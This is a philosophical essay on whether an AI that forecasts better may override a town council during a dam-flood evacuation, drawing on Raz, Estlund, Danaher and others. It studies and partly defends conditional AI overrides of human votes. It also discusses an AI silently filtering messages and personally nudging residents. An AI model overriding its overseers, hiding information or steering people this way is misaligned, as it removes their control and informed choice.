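Pilots must follow a collision-avoidance advisory because they are more likely to avoid a crash by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built a general theory of authority on a similar idea. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify a person in submitting to someone else's will. He answers that an authority is legitimate if it helps people do what they already have good reason to do, a view he calls the service conception. He was writing about officials and laws, not machines, but his theory strongly supports the fourth premise of the argument for overriding, that judging better gives a right to decide.

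### When an authority is legitimate

Under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on "reasons which already independently apply to the subjects" (quoted in Placani, 2021, *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*). The town's AI system should therefore consider what matters to residents, such as drowning, accidents on the road and leaving elderly relatives behind. If its operators had set it up to protect the water company from compensation claims, an order to stay would fail this test even if staying were right.

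Under Raz's normal justification thesis, an authority's directives normally bind someone if she is likely to follow the reasons that apply to her better by treating the directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons herself. Whether this holds depends on the person and the question. An AI might have authority about the water level but not about closing the hospital, and over a councillor who has never seen a reservoir but not over the engineer at the dam. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz accepts that a government may lack authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs.

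Raz also accepts that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. He calls this the independence condition. Placani's example is a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members who don't care about the toys lose nothing by leaving the decision to the board, but the condition may fail for a member for whom making that choice is an important part of running her own life. Similarly, few residents want to work out the water level for themselves, but many would want to decide for themselves whether to leave a dying parent who refuses to move.

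If an authority meets these conditions, its directive pre-empts people's own reasons, which means it replaces the reasons it was supposed to weigh and is not just added to them. Similarly, neither side in a dispute may reopen it after a court's verdict. A councillor may still think the AI is wrong, but she should not act on that opinion. The directive replaces only reasons within the AI's remit. If the town asked the AI to judge the danger from the water, its order does not cancel the council's separate duty to keep the hospital running.

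On its own, the normal justification thesis seems to give authority to too many advisers. It implies that a more accurate AI in another country would have a better claim to direct the town than the town's own system. Raz discusses the related criticism that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. If such a bond is necessary, an AI that officials installed without asking anyone would lack it, however accurate its forecasts.

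### Giving advice great weight

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, argues that the normal justification thesis neither generally gives an individual good reason to accept someone's directives as binding nor explains when a state is morally legitimate. His example is a doctor who tells him to eat more fruit and vegetables. She knows more about his health than he does, so he should give her advice great weight. But if giving it that weight is enough to benefit from her knowledge, he has no self-interested reason to stop acting on his own judgement.

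Himma allows exceptions. Obedience may be rational if the adviser is infallible and sincere, if the person being advised is entirely incompetent to judge, or if that person knows too little to second-guess the adviser without a serious risk of disaster. Himma is tempted to think people can rarely second-guess an authority well, but says only evidence can settle how often they can.

Evidence on AI advice suggests the exceptions may be common. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled, and people trying to spot fake hotel reviews did worse with an AI's help than the AI did alone. People like these lose some of the benefit of good advice when they weigh it against their own opinion. This weakens Himma's argument that it is enough to give such advice great weight, at least for a council that knows little about dams.

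It does not follow that the adviser may use force. A patient might be wise to obey her doctor in everything, yet the doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. The patient's reason to defer does not give the doctor a right to override her. Raz can accept this example, since a decision about one's own body may fail the independence condition, and he says that his conditions are not always sufficient for legitimacy. So even on his theory, proof of better judgement would not by itself establish the fourth premise.

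### Whether the town can know

Raz adds that people must be able to find out whether an authority meets his conditions, since otherwise they would obey the right one only by luck. Placani doubts that they can, for three reasons.

The first is a difference between believing something and acting as if it were true. Someone may believe that a tall ladder is stable but still refuse to climb it until she has checked. Conversely, Placani argues, evidence that people do better by treating an AI's orders as binding is a reason to act as if the AI were legitimate, not a reason to believe that it is. Raz could reply that, on his theory, an authority is legitimate mostly because it helps people do better, so evidence that an AI does this is also evidence that it is legitimate. This objection therefore seems the weakest of the three. Placani does point out, though, that if the council obeys the AI because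 it mistakenly believes the AI is reliable, that belief may explain and excuse the decision but does not justify it.

The second reason is that people may be unable to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz concedes that it is then undetermined whether a person is subject to the authority. The daughter of the dying parent could know the exact chance of a flood and still not know whether the AI's order binds her.

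Placani's third reason is that Raz never fully explains what "right reason" requires. Residents who disagree about how much danger to impose on frail people will also disagree about which past evacuations were correct, and therefore about whether the AI has a good record.

An opaque AI system makes these problems worse. A court usually explains what it considered, but if the system only gives an instruction to stay, the council cannot tell whether it allowed for residents who cannot walk. The council therefore does not know which of its own reasons the instruction is supposed to replace. Placani also cites Margaret Martin's argument that Raz makes two conflicting demands. People must keep checking an authority's decisions against their own reasons to know whether it is legitimate, but pre-emption requires them to put those reasons aside.

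Testing the system beforehand, as engineers do with collision-avoidance systems, can ease the conflict. A town can test even an opaque forecasting system by comparing its predictions with outcomes. This could take many tests, though. In the earlier example of eleven councillors following one rumour, an AI needed to be 97.9 per cent accurate to justify blocking an evacuation. To be 95 per cent confident that the AI is at least that accurate, the town would need about 140 realistic trials in a row without a wrong prediction, because 0.979 to the power of 141 is about 0.05. Those trials would also have to include nights with stuck gauges and false reports.

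### Obeying and weighing in the same disagreement

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how people should form beliefs when an AI is more reliable than they are. One answer is pre-emption, which means replacing one's own reasons for a belief with the AI's verdict. The main argument for it is the AI's track record. Suppose a councillor is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 85 per cent. If she always follows the AI, she is right 85 per cent of the time. If she trusts her own judgement on one decision in five, chosen at random, that falls to 82 per cent. Exceptions help only if she is right more than half the time when she departs from the AI's answer.

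Lange rejects pre-emption because the AI may have missed something the user knows, and shows no hesitation that would warn her. A doctor who adopts a diagnosis without the reasoning behind it may also be left with no reasons of her own. Lange proposes that people treat the AI's output as a strong reason to weigh with the rest. They should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system
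- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors
- an equally reliable human or AI disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the system may not have considered.

Otherwise, they should defer.

Suppose the dam has a 2 per cent chance of failing before anyone gives an opinion. The AI, which is right 85 per cent of the time, predicts that the dam will hold, which lowers the chance of failure to about 0.4 per cent. A councillor then phones the engineer, who says that a gate has jammed. No gauge monitors the gate. If such a report is 20 times as likely when the dam is going to fail as when it isn't, and is independent of the AI's errors, the chance rises to 6.7 per cent, which is above the earlier threshold of 4.8 per cent for leaving.

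Suppose that instead of phoning the engineer, the councillor hears a rumour that the wall has cracked. If such rumours are equally common whether or not the dam is going to fail, hearing one leaves the chance of failure at 0.4 per cent. But a frightened council may find the rumour as convincing as the engineer's report.

| New evidence | True chance of failure | If the AI's verdict pre-empts | If a frightened council weighs everything |
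|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer reports a jammed gate | 6.7% | Stay (wrong) | Leave (right) |
| Rumour of a cracked wall | 0.4% | Stay (right) | Leave (wrong) |

Weighing is better than pre-emption if the council can tell good evidence from bad, and worse otherwise. Lange's fourth exception covers the jammed gate, but it could also cover the rumour, since the gauges don't record cracks either. Lange's rule is also closer to pre-emption than "weigh with the rest" suggests, because someone who finds none of the four exceptions follows the AI.

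Raz's version of pre-emption may be more flexible than the one in the table. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he leaves open whether a directive binds people when it is clearly wrong, and distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which includes a fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A much larger error might be impossible to spot without adding everything up again. The simulation's omission of the jammed gate is more like the missing fraction, because nobody has to rerun the simulation to notice it.

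The council could combine the two views by making an exception only for evidence that someone has checked at its source. It could then ask the AI for a new assessment that includes the gate, as Lange also suggests. Lange accepts that few current systems would qualify as authorities, although some medical imaging tools come close because they do a narrow job and doctors have tested them carefully.

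### Overriding people for their own good

Even if the AI is right about the danger, a resident may say that the danger is hers to accept. Overriding her choice for her own good, without her consent, would be paternalism. Soft paternalism is limited to choices that are uninformed or not really voluntary, while hard paternalism also includes overriding informed, voluntary ones.

The classic example of soft paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible rather than certain, Mill says the official should only warn the man and let him decide whether to cross, unless he is a child or too agitated to think clearly.

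Suppose a resident wants to flee because she has heard that the dam wall has cracked. A soft paternalist could stop her long enough to show her the gauge readings. If she understands them and still wants to go, only hard paternalism would justify keeping her at home. Soft paternalism therefore supports giving people the AI's forecast more than it supports letting the AI override them. It could justify an override if there were no time to explain, or if people were too frightened to take in information. But fear alone would not justify one, since frightened people can often still understand a forecast, and most disaster research has found that they behave sensibly.

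In *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman defends controlling the evidence people see so that they reach more accurate beliefs. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury that might give them too much weight. The practice departs from the usual principle that people should consider all the evidence they can get. In the town, an AI could remove unconfirmed messages before they reach the council. The council would still vote freely, so the AI would not be overriding it.

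In court, the rules of evidence are public, and lawyers can argue before a judge about what the jury should hear. An AI filter would also need public rules and a way to challenge its decisions. If it removed messages without telling anyone, the council could not object, and the engineer's warning about the gate might be lost along with the rumours. Labelling messages as unconfirmed would be safer than hiding them. Officials who withhold information may also misjudge how people would react, as they have when they expected panic.

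### When a mistake harms other people

The objection that people may accept their own risks does not apply when a council imposes risks on others. If six of the eleven councillors follow a rumour and order everyone out, frail residents may die on the road, including some who may have wanted to stay. Overriding the six could protect these residents, and Mill held that preventing harm to others is a good reason for interfering with someone's freedom. In this respect, the case for overriding a group is stronger than the case for overriding one person's decision about her own life.

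But a group does not have a single mind that can be too frightened to decide. The five councillors who doubted the rumour were thinking clearly, so the other six's panic is no reason to take away the five's votes, as an AI with the power to decide would. When the AI is right, the five at least get the result they wanted, although their judgement plays no part in it. When it is wrong, it overrules a majority who judged correctly and harms the people who relied on them. With the independent council in the earlier calculation, the AI would be wrong in about two overrides out of three.

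The right to prevent harm is also narrower than the right to decide. A passenger may grab the wheel if the driver is about to hit a child, but she may not choose the route home. Similarly, a grave and immediate danger to other people might justify an AI in stopping one order without giving it continuing power over evacuations. The philosopher David Estlund makes a related objection to epistocracy, which is rule by those more likely to decide correctly. He argues that being right does not give someone authority over others.

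The town could avoid part of the conflict by dividing the decision. Adults who would risk only their own lives could choose whether to leave after seeing the forecast. The council would still have to decide about children, the hospital, the buses and the use of the bridge. This division is imperfect, because rescuers may have to risk their lives for people who stay, but it would reduce the number of people the council or an AI has to overrule.

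### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

The best way to give an AI a right to override people may be to ask them beforehand. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. This is self-binding, or agreeing in calm conditions to be overruled in specified later ones. If the town voted in January to let the AI block evacuations during a flood, an override in March would carry out the town's own decision. The vote would also give the AI something like the bond that Raz's critics say an authority needs with the people it directs.

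Some patients already make such agreements. Dutch law lets people with a recurring mental illness sign a directive, while they are well, that authorises treatment during a later episode even if they refuse it at the time. These patients often know from experience how an episode affects their judgement. People in a town that has never had a dam failure do not know how their council would behave during one, and they may underestimate the danger while they feel safe, so a decision they make when calm is not necessarily wiser than one made in the emergency.

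Someone also has to declare the emergency. If the AI does, it decides when its own power begins. If the council does, it may refuse when frightened. A fixed trigger such as a water-gauge reading avoids both problems, but it can't measure the council's state of mind. In the earlier example with a false rumour on one night in five, the council alone was right 81 per cent of the time. A trigger that fired on every rumour night and no others would have raised that to 96 per cent. If the trigger fired on 90 per cent of rumour nights and 10 per cent of clear ones, the town would be right 93 per cent of the time, still a large improvement. If those figures were 60 and 40 per cent, accuracy would fall to 85 per cent, no better than letting the AI decide every night.

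It is also hard to decide who should be able to revoke the AI's power once the flood has begun. If a simple majority can do so at any time, the AI's decision is only a default. If nobody can, a stuck gauge could mislead the AI and leave residents trapped below a failing dam. Ulysses could safely order his crew to ignore him because nothing he might learn from the Sirens would make it wise to steer towards them. The council, however, may learn something that changes the right decision, such as the news about the gate. The agreement could therefore let a simple majority end the override if the engineer confirms a fault, but require nine votes out of eleven if the council has no new evidence. The override could also expire after a few hours unless someone outside the council, such as a judge, renews it.

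The people who never agreed are harder to answer. Suppose 60 per cent of residents vote for the plan in January. The plan isn't self-binding for the other 40 per cent, or for anyone who moves to the town in February. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster did much to make the comparison with Ulysses famous, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he came to doubt that it fits most constitutions, because they often involve one group binding others rather than a society binding itself. Requiring everyone's consent would not work. If each of eleven councillors independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, all eleven would agree only 31 per cent of the time, and in a town of thousands unanimity would be almost impossible.

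Ordinary laws also bind people who voted against them, so a lack of consent does not by itself make the plan illegitimate. But opponents of an ordinary law can campaign to repeal it while it is in force, whereas under this plan they lose that option just when the plan affects them most. A new vote every year would help newcomers and people who have changed their minds. A separate vote for the district below the dam would help more, because its residents would bear most of the risk if the AI were wrong. With these safeguards, self-binding gives an AI a much better claim to decide for others than accuracy alone, though dissenters would still live under other people's decision.

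### Steering people without overruling them

An AI might also get people to stay by changing how it presents their options. This is called a nudge if it leaves all the options open. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives the example of employers who enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Supporters of nudging sometimes call it "soft paternalism", meaning influence without force, not the sense used above.

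Koralus summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's defence of nudging. Sunstein argues that it is pointless to object to nudges in general, because people always choose within some arrangement of options. He adds that many nudges make people better off, but that officials should be open about them and avoid manipulation. His argument about defaults fits an evacuation well. If the council has not decided by three in the morning, residents will either stay or be ordered to leave, and someone has to choose that default beforehand.

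Koralus accepts that defaults can be useful but denies that deliberate steering is inevitable. The streets of many old cities grew up without a planner, and many choices come out much the same however they are worded. He also cites a 2022 reanalysis that found no evidence that nudges work after allowing for journals' preference for positive results. That finding weakens the case for nudges, but also makes them seem less dangerous. The persuasion experiments suggest that an AI that can hold a long conversation may have much more influence than a default on a form.

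Koralus is mainly concerned that AI can nudge each person differently. If one shopper sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience from which to question the policy. Suppose the AI texts one family about the cold school hall and another about neighbours who have decided to stay. Both families can still leave, but neither can tell how the town is steering people as a whole. Koralus warns that nudging on this scale could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism", which is a prediction, not a finding. Sending everyone the same message and publishing it would remove much of the problem, but the message would be less relevant to each family.

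Koralus also fears that a central system would stop people from learning through their own choices, as buyers and sellers do in a market or researchers do in science. This argument is stronger for pensions than for floods. Rumours also spread without central control, and one night may not give people enough time to discover that a rumour is false. His alternative, AI that asks questions to help people think, as Socrates did, would still be useful in the town. Asking "Has anyone here seen the crack?" might do more to stop a rumour than a carefully worded message, and the council would still reach its own conclusion.

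People can lose autonomy, the ability to govern their own decisions, even if nobody tries to steer them. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that autonomy requires both competence and values of one's own. AI can reduce competence straight away because it seldom signals when it is failing. A radiologist who sees that a patient has moved during a scan knows the image will be poor, but an AI may give a wrong answer with full confidence. Competence can also decline over time. In one study they describe, students gave better feedback on one another's work with an AI's help, but did significantly worse once the researchers removed it.

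Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may reasonably give up some ability to write code unaided if she produces better work with AI. But in the town, relying on AI could weaken people's skills until overriding them became justified. Suppose the town leaves floods to an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, although a majority of its independent council is right 92 per cent of the time. After ten years, each member's accuracy has fallen from 70 per cent to 60, and the majority's to 75. The AI has not improved, but it now meets the normal justification thesis. To keep a real choice about who decides, the town would have to hold regular drills in which the council works without the AI.

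### Choices with no best option

The claim that an AI judges better makes sense only if one option is better than the other, and Ruth Chang argues that some options are instead on a par. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of choosing between becoming a physician and a philosopher. If helping patients and seeking the truth are on a par for someone, she can drift into one career without endorsing it, or she can commit to what one career stands for, which gives her a new reason to prefer it.

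Villiger argues that AI can help people commit by talking through the options or suggesting a reason they then adopt as their own. If someone only wants to drift, the AI can take the place of a coin toss. But letting the AI choose and simply going along with it would be a mistake, because the commitment would then not rest on the person's own reasons.

A system that learns from behaviour may not detect that a choice is hard. In Villiger's example, someone for whom tennis and football are on a par commits to tennis and keeps playing it. An AI that sees only her choices will infer that she always preferred tennis or, if she had instead drifted between the two, that she was indifferent. Either way, it overlooks a decision that was hers to make. Likewise, if earlier councils always chose to stay with residents who could not travel, an AI might treat that commitment as evidence that staying was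 the better option.

*Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that current machine-learning agents can neither identify hard choices nor resolve them. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, Chang says that designers should teach AI to recognise hard choices and hand them back to people, although she expects this to be expensive. Villiger suggests looking for signs of a hard choice, such as values that differ in kind where neither dominates the other. This is only an outline of a method, and a system that handed back every difficult question would be of little use during a flood.

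The decision also depends heavily on the facts. If wrongly staying is 20 times as harmful as wrongly leaving, a 0.4 per cent chance of failure clearly favours staying and a 50 per cent chance clearly favours leaving. The decision may be hard only when the chance lies somewhere between these, or when residents cannot agree on how much worse wrongly staying would be. A good forecast can therefore make an apparently hard choice easy. Villiger's analysis assumes an AI that works under ideal conditions, so the limit he describes would remain even if its forecasts were perfect.

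He is also writing about individuals, and a commitment is harder to explain in a group. If six councillors commit the town to staying with those who cannot travel, the other five have made no such commitment and may reasonably ask why the six should choose for them. But an AI could not answer them by pointing to its accuracy, because if the options really are on a par, the six have made no mistake for it to correct.

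## Democratic objections that remain if the AI is more accurate

Suppose one option really is better, and the AI finds it more often than any council, expert or electorate would. Residents then cannot object that the AI makes more mistakes than they do. If they still want to decide for themselves, they need a reason that does not depend on how good their decisions are.

Philosophers have argued about this in the case of human experts since Plato proposed that philosophers should rule. David Estlund, who introduced the word "epistocracy", breaks the case for it into three tenets:

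- Truth: some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on who wins the vote.
- Knowledge: some people know better than others which decisions those are.
- Authority: the people who know better should have political power over the rest.

Some democrats deny the truth tenet and treat politics as a matter of preference, but Viehoff (2016) points out in *Authority and Expertise* that this makes it hard to explain how people criticise politicians and choose between candidates. Others deny the knowledge tenet, but they cannot do so here because we are assuming that the AI knows better. Estlund disputes only the authority tenet, which closely matches the fourth premise of the argument for overriding.

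### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to having the authority to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" This shows only that authority needs some justification beyond expertise, so Estlund adds that the justification must be one that all qualified (roughly, reasonable) points of view could accept.

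In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund applies the requirement to a proposal to give economists or college graduates extra votes. Some citizens might doubt that such a group would decide better, however educated it is. Estlund does not claim that they would be right, but he argues that as long as their doubt is not unreasonable, we cannot expect everyone to accept the group's expertise as a reason to obey it.

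A resident of the town may reasonably distrust a system made by a company she has never heard of. A long public record of correct forecasts could make it unreasonable for her to keep doubting the system's predictions about water. She could still reasonably doubt whether it gives the right weight to frail people's safety, because a record of forecasts can't settle that.

According to Christopher Jay, Estlund wants governments to avoid what he calls primary bads, such as war, famine and epidemics. Epistocracy might avoid them more reliably than democracy, but Estlund rules it out because it fails the acceptability requirement.

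In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) replies that the requirement does not block every argument for epistocracy, and that Estlund considers too few versions of epistocracy. Estlund imagines a stable elite who are wiser in general. But Danaher explains in *The Threat of Algocracy* that people can also know better about a few decisions for a short time. The engineer at the dam is in this position during the flood, and so is an AI that only forecasts water levels. Residents have less to fear from giving either one narrow, temporary power than from creating a permanent ruling class.

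Lippert-Rasmussen's own reason for rejecting the authority tenet is that the available options may depend on who decides. Suppose 100 people below the dam cannot walk. If the council orders an evacuation, volunteers get 90 of them out. If the AI orders it, fewer neighbours volunteer, and only 70 get out. On nights when the dam is going to fail, the council gives the order 85 per cent of the time and the AI 95 per cent. The council then saves 76.5 people on average (0.85 × 90) and the AI only 66.5 (0.95 × 70), although the AI is more accurate. This objection would disappear if neighbours volunteered just as readily for the AI.

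### How would people know whom to obey?

Viehoff tries to reject epistocracy without relying on Estlund's requirement, because critics have questioned whether there is a principled way to decide which points of view are qualified. Like Raz, he thinks an expert's authority could be justified if obeying her made up for other people's unreliability. But people benefit only if they can identify the right expert reliably enough to do better by obeying her than by using their own judgement.

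Suppose a resident is right 70 per cent of the time on her own. The town's AI is right 85 per cent of the time, and a rival system is right only 50 per cent. If she cannot tell which system is better and picks one at random, she will be right 67.5 per cent of the time and would do better to trust herself. She gains from relying on a system only if she picks the better one more than about 57 per cent of the time.

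On factual questions, people can often recognise an expert without being one. Someone who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and patients can compare doctors' success rates. Viehoff argues that moral expertise is different because people can check an expert's moral record only against their own considered views. A resident who believes that nobody should ever be left behind will think badly of a system that sometimes leaves people behind, while her neighbour may think it wise. They therefore have reason to follow different experts, but political authority requires most of the community to follow the same one.

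This objection applies to an AI whenever its orders contain a moral judgement, but Viehoff sets aside cases where citizens have already chosen the aim democratically. For instance, if they have a duty to slow the spread of a disease and can best do so by obeying the government's chief scientist, she may have authority over how they do it. The AI would be in a similar position if the council had decided in advance how much worse drowning is than a needless evacuation.

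People could also agree to obey whoever has some visible mark, without checking that person's competence, as children obey their parents. Viehoff doubts that this would work in politics, because power brings money and admiration. People would therefore acquire the mark without the competence, and usually nobody would be able to correct the arrangement. The company that sells an AI has a similar incentive because it wants contracts, though the AI itself may have no use for admiration. Residents who have learned to obey any order with the town's seal on it would keep obeying after an update that made the system worse.

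### Donahue's remaining objection

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group.

Some democratic objections to giving educated people more power might fail against an AI. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, describes democracy as "symmetrical subjection", in which nobody has legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. Giving educated people extra votes breaks this symmetry between citizens. An AI that ruled everyone would not break it if nobody controlled the AI, because no citizen would have more power than another. But citizens would still be subject to a ruler over whom they had no power. Estlund's acceptability requirement also seems to survive, since people can reasonably distrust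 a machine as well as a ruling class.

Donahue thinks that under any form of epistocracy, including rule by AI, a people would not have adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means the people as a whole, since individuals could still be brave or generous in their own lives.

If one country abolishes slavery after decades of campaigning, and an AI abolishes it in another on its first day in power, the citizens of the first country have achieved something together that those of the second have not. But the enslaved people in the second country are free decades sooner, and few of them would have agreed to wait so that their fellow citizens could reach the right conclusion unaided. Leaving a people to correct its own moral errors can therefore do great harm to those it is slowest to protect.

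The objection also needs an account of why a people's achievements matter apart from what happens to its members. Estlund is sceptical of a related idea, that a people is a single agent with its own right to govern itself. He argues that even if such an agent existed, we would need further reasons to think it deserved moral concern in its own right. Donahue could reply that individuals benefit from belonging to a people that has done something worthwhile. That is plausible, but the benefit would have to be very large to outweigh many preventable deaths.

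A single override during a flood does little damage to a people's record. The town can still decide how to prepare, whom to compensate and whether to trust the system again, and residents can still rescue one another. The people who rebuilt the mosque wall in Southport did not need control over policing. Donahue's objection is much stronger against permanent AI rule, because the town would no longer make any of its own public decisions.

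Overrides can also come close to permanent rule, even when they are rare. If a council makes 200 decisions a year and an AI overrides two, the council keeps 99 per cent of them. But if those two are about whom to rescue and the rest are about parking and refuse collection, the AI has taken most of the town's chances of moral achievement. The strength of Donahue's objection to an emergency power therefore depends on what the AI decides as well as how often it decides.

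### Rule that people cannot follow

Danaher calls a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions an "algocracy". This can happen without machines seizing power, as in his example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products sit side by side. The method is efficient, but workers cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. They know what the system is for but cannot follow how it works.

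Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it. He argues that increasing reliance on algorithms limits both, and so threatens the legitimacy of those decisions even if the results improve.

He thinks people need to know more than a system's general purpose. If a tax authority's algorithm picks them for investigation, they need to be able to examine and challenge the factors it relies on, though not every line of its code. This is difficult because companies and governments keep systems secret, machine-learning systems produce rules that even their programmers struggle to interpret, and each algorithm works together with many others.

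Danaher argues that having people review an algorithm's decisions does not solve the problem either. If nobody can interpret the system, the reviewers can check very little. If only specialists can interpret it, everyone else has to trust them, and rule by experts replaces rule by algorithms. He does not conclude that governments should dismantle these systems, because they can improve results and might treat people more fairly than biased officials do. But he is pessimistic about finding a way to keep these benefits without losing participation and understanding.

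Danaher's two requirements, participation and understanding, are not equally convincing. After an election by secret ballot, nobody can say exactly why the winner won, and voters do not have to give reasons. Most people still accept the result, largely because everyone could take part. If that is why they accept it, losing participation is a more serious objection to AI rule than losing understanding. A town could restore some participation by letting residents set the system's aims and watch it being tested, although they would still have no part in the decisions it makes.

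Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. A minister who hides her reasons, for example, may breach her duty to account for her actions. Volkov holds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense. The standards of legitimacy for human governments therefore apply to them with less force, and opponents of algocracy need a different argument.

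This reply weakens the objection to the machine more than the objection to the people who install it. Councillors who owe residents an explanation cannot end that duty by giving the decision to a system that has no duties. If anything, residents are worse off when nobody owes them an explanation. Volkov's argument would help most if no person or institution were responsible for the AI.

### Who has power over whom?

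*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) argues that if an AI system only follows rules that people have programmed, or if its designers or operators effectively control it, then those people hold the power and the system is their tool. If the system has learned its own behaviour and works at a speed and scale that they cannot control, it may exercise power itself, even if it is not conscious or morally responsible. Roughly, it must be able to affect people substantially and to act differently, without being under someone else's effective control.

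People may or may not be able to control the town's AI. If officials choose how much weight it gives to the harm of a needless evacuation, they are partly responsible for an order to stay, and residents should be able to challenge them about it. Residents then do not have equal power over the system, because some people in the town hall or at the supplier can use it to control everyone else. If nobody can control the system, residents are equal in this respect, but they have nobody to vote out. Defenders of AI rule therefore cannot claim both that it gives no faction power over others and that responsible humans remain in control of it.

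Lazar also distinguishes between how deeply power affects a person, how much of her life it covers and how many people it reaches. An AI that can stop someone from evacuating below a failing dam has power over whether she lives, but only over one choice on one night. That power becomes more worrying if 300 towns buy the same system, because one change by its supplier could alter evacuation decisions in all of them, whereas 300 separate councils would seldom change their decisions at the same time.

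### A decision that a person must make

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, objects to AI making decisions about someone's life or liberty, even when human experts agree that the decisions are right. She argues that respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own such decisions, which means more than having someone to blame for mistakes. In her view, people share vulnerabilities and are responsible for one another, and they abandon some of that responsibility when they leave these decisions to a machine.

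Susienka is especially concerned with people whose roles already give them obligations, such as judges, doctors and citizens. She argues that a judge who leaves a sentence to an AI degrades the dignity of both the defendant and the judge. In the town, the councillors who order people to stay below the dam know some of them and, unlike an AI, will have to face the families if the dam fails.

The collision-avoidance system on aircraft seems to be a counterexample to Susienka's argument, because it decides matters of life and death and hardly anyone thinks it wrongs the passengers. The argument might allow for it, because the system makes no judgement about any particular passenger, and people took responsibility in advance for the rule that pilots must follow it. By the same reasoning, an AI that stops an evacuation because the road is flooded is easier to accept than one that chooses which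 residents to rescue first.

Respecting a claim to a human decision could also harm people. Suppose judges wrongly jail 100 of every 1,000 defendants and an AI would wrongly jail 70. Keeping the judges to protect everyone's dignity would then wrongly jail 30 more people, some of whom would surely have preferred the AI. Courts could let each defendant choose, although a prosecutor might treat choosing the judge as a sign of guilt. A council cannot offer each resident the same choice about an evacuation order that binds them all.

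Using a more accurate AI might still preserve some of what Susienka values. A judge could study its recommendation, adopt it as her own and answer for it to the defendant. The AI would then be advising the judge rather than overriding her, but this would satisfy Susienka only if she really considered the case. The experiments on cognitive surrender suggest that many people would simply approve the AI's recommendation.

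### What the losers of a bad vote can claim

People who could be harmed by a bad decision have a stake in it, as do residents who want to take part in making it. If a frightened majority sends frail residents onto a dangerous road because of a false rumour, the survivors could fairly ask what gave the majority the right to decide for them. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy in this way. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes him accepting that knowledge alone does not justify power. He argues instead from an "anti-authority tenet", roughly that incompetent people should not have power over others. For example, a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence without first proving that someone else has a right to try her.

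Estlund takes a similar challenge seriously in *Epistocratic Paternalism*. A person's vote helps impose laws on other people as well as herself, so her claim to it is weaker than her claim to make mistakes in her own life. Almost everyone already accepts some limit on voting based on competence, such as excluding young children. Estlund argues that democrats must answer this challenge with more than an appeal to equality, though he does not conclude that epistocracy is right.

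He suggests that the right to an equal say might give way when there is a large enough "competence gap". People's competence would also have to be below some threshold, so it would not be enough for the AI to be better than people who already decide well. The override would also have to improve the decision substantially.

On the earlier figures, the council's majority was right on 99 per cent of clear nights, so an AI would have had few errors to correct. But on nights with a false rumour it was right only 8 per cent of the time, far worse than tossing a coin. If incompetence can ever justify suspending a council's power, it does so on those nights. The same argument gives little support to permanent AI rule, even by a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, because the council is already highly competent on most nights.

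Taking power away from an incompetent group also leaves open who should have it next. A neighbouring town's council, a judge or a panel of engineers might take over until morning. If one of them would do nearly as well as the AI, residents could avoid the worst errors and still have human decision-makers who owe them an explanation. The case for the AI is strongest when it is much more accurate than any of these alternatives and there is no time to call them.

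### Courts and central banks

Democracies already let unelected bodies overrule majorities. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike down laws that parliament has passed. The Bank of England has set interest rates since 1997, partly because politicians might otherwise cut them before an election and leave voters with higher inflation later. If these arrangements are legitimate, giving a decision to an unelected body, even one chosen for its expertise, cannot be undemocratic in itself.

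Viehoff's distinction between obeying experts and giving them office helps to explain why many people accept this. The Bank's officials have authority because elected politicians created the office, not merely because they know more economics than other people. Expertise is a reason to choose one candidate for the office over another. Similarly, a town could create an emergency office with limited powers and let an AI fill it. Residents would then owe obedience to the office, whether or not they could judge the AI. This is the best answer to Viehoff's objection, but he adds that equality may be part of what gives an office its authority. If so, designers should be slow to sacrifice equality for greater accuracy.

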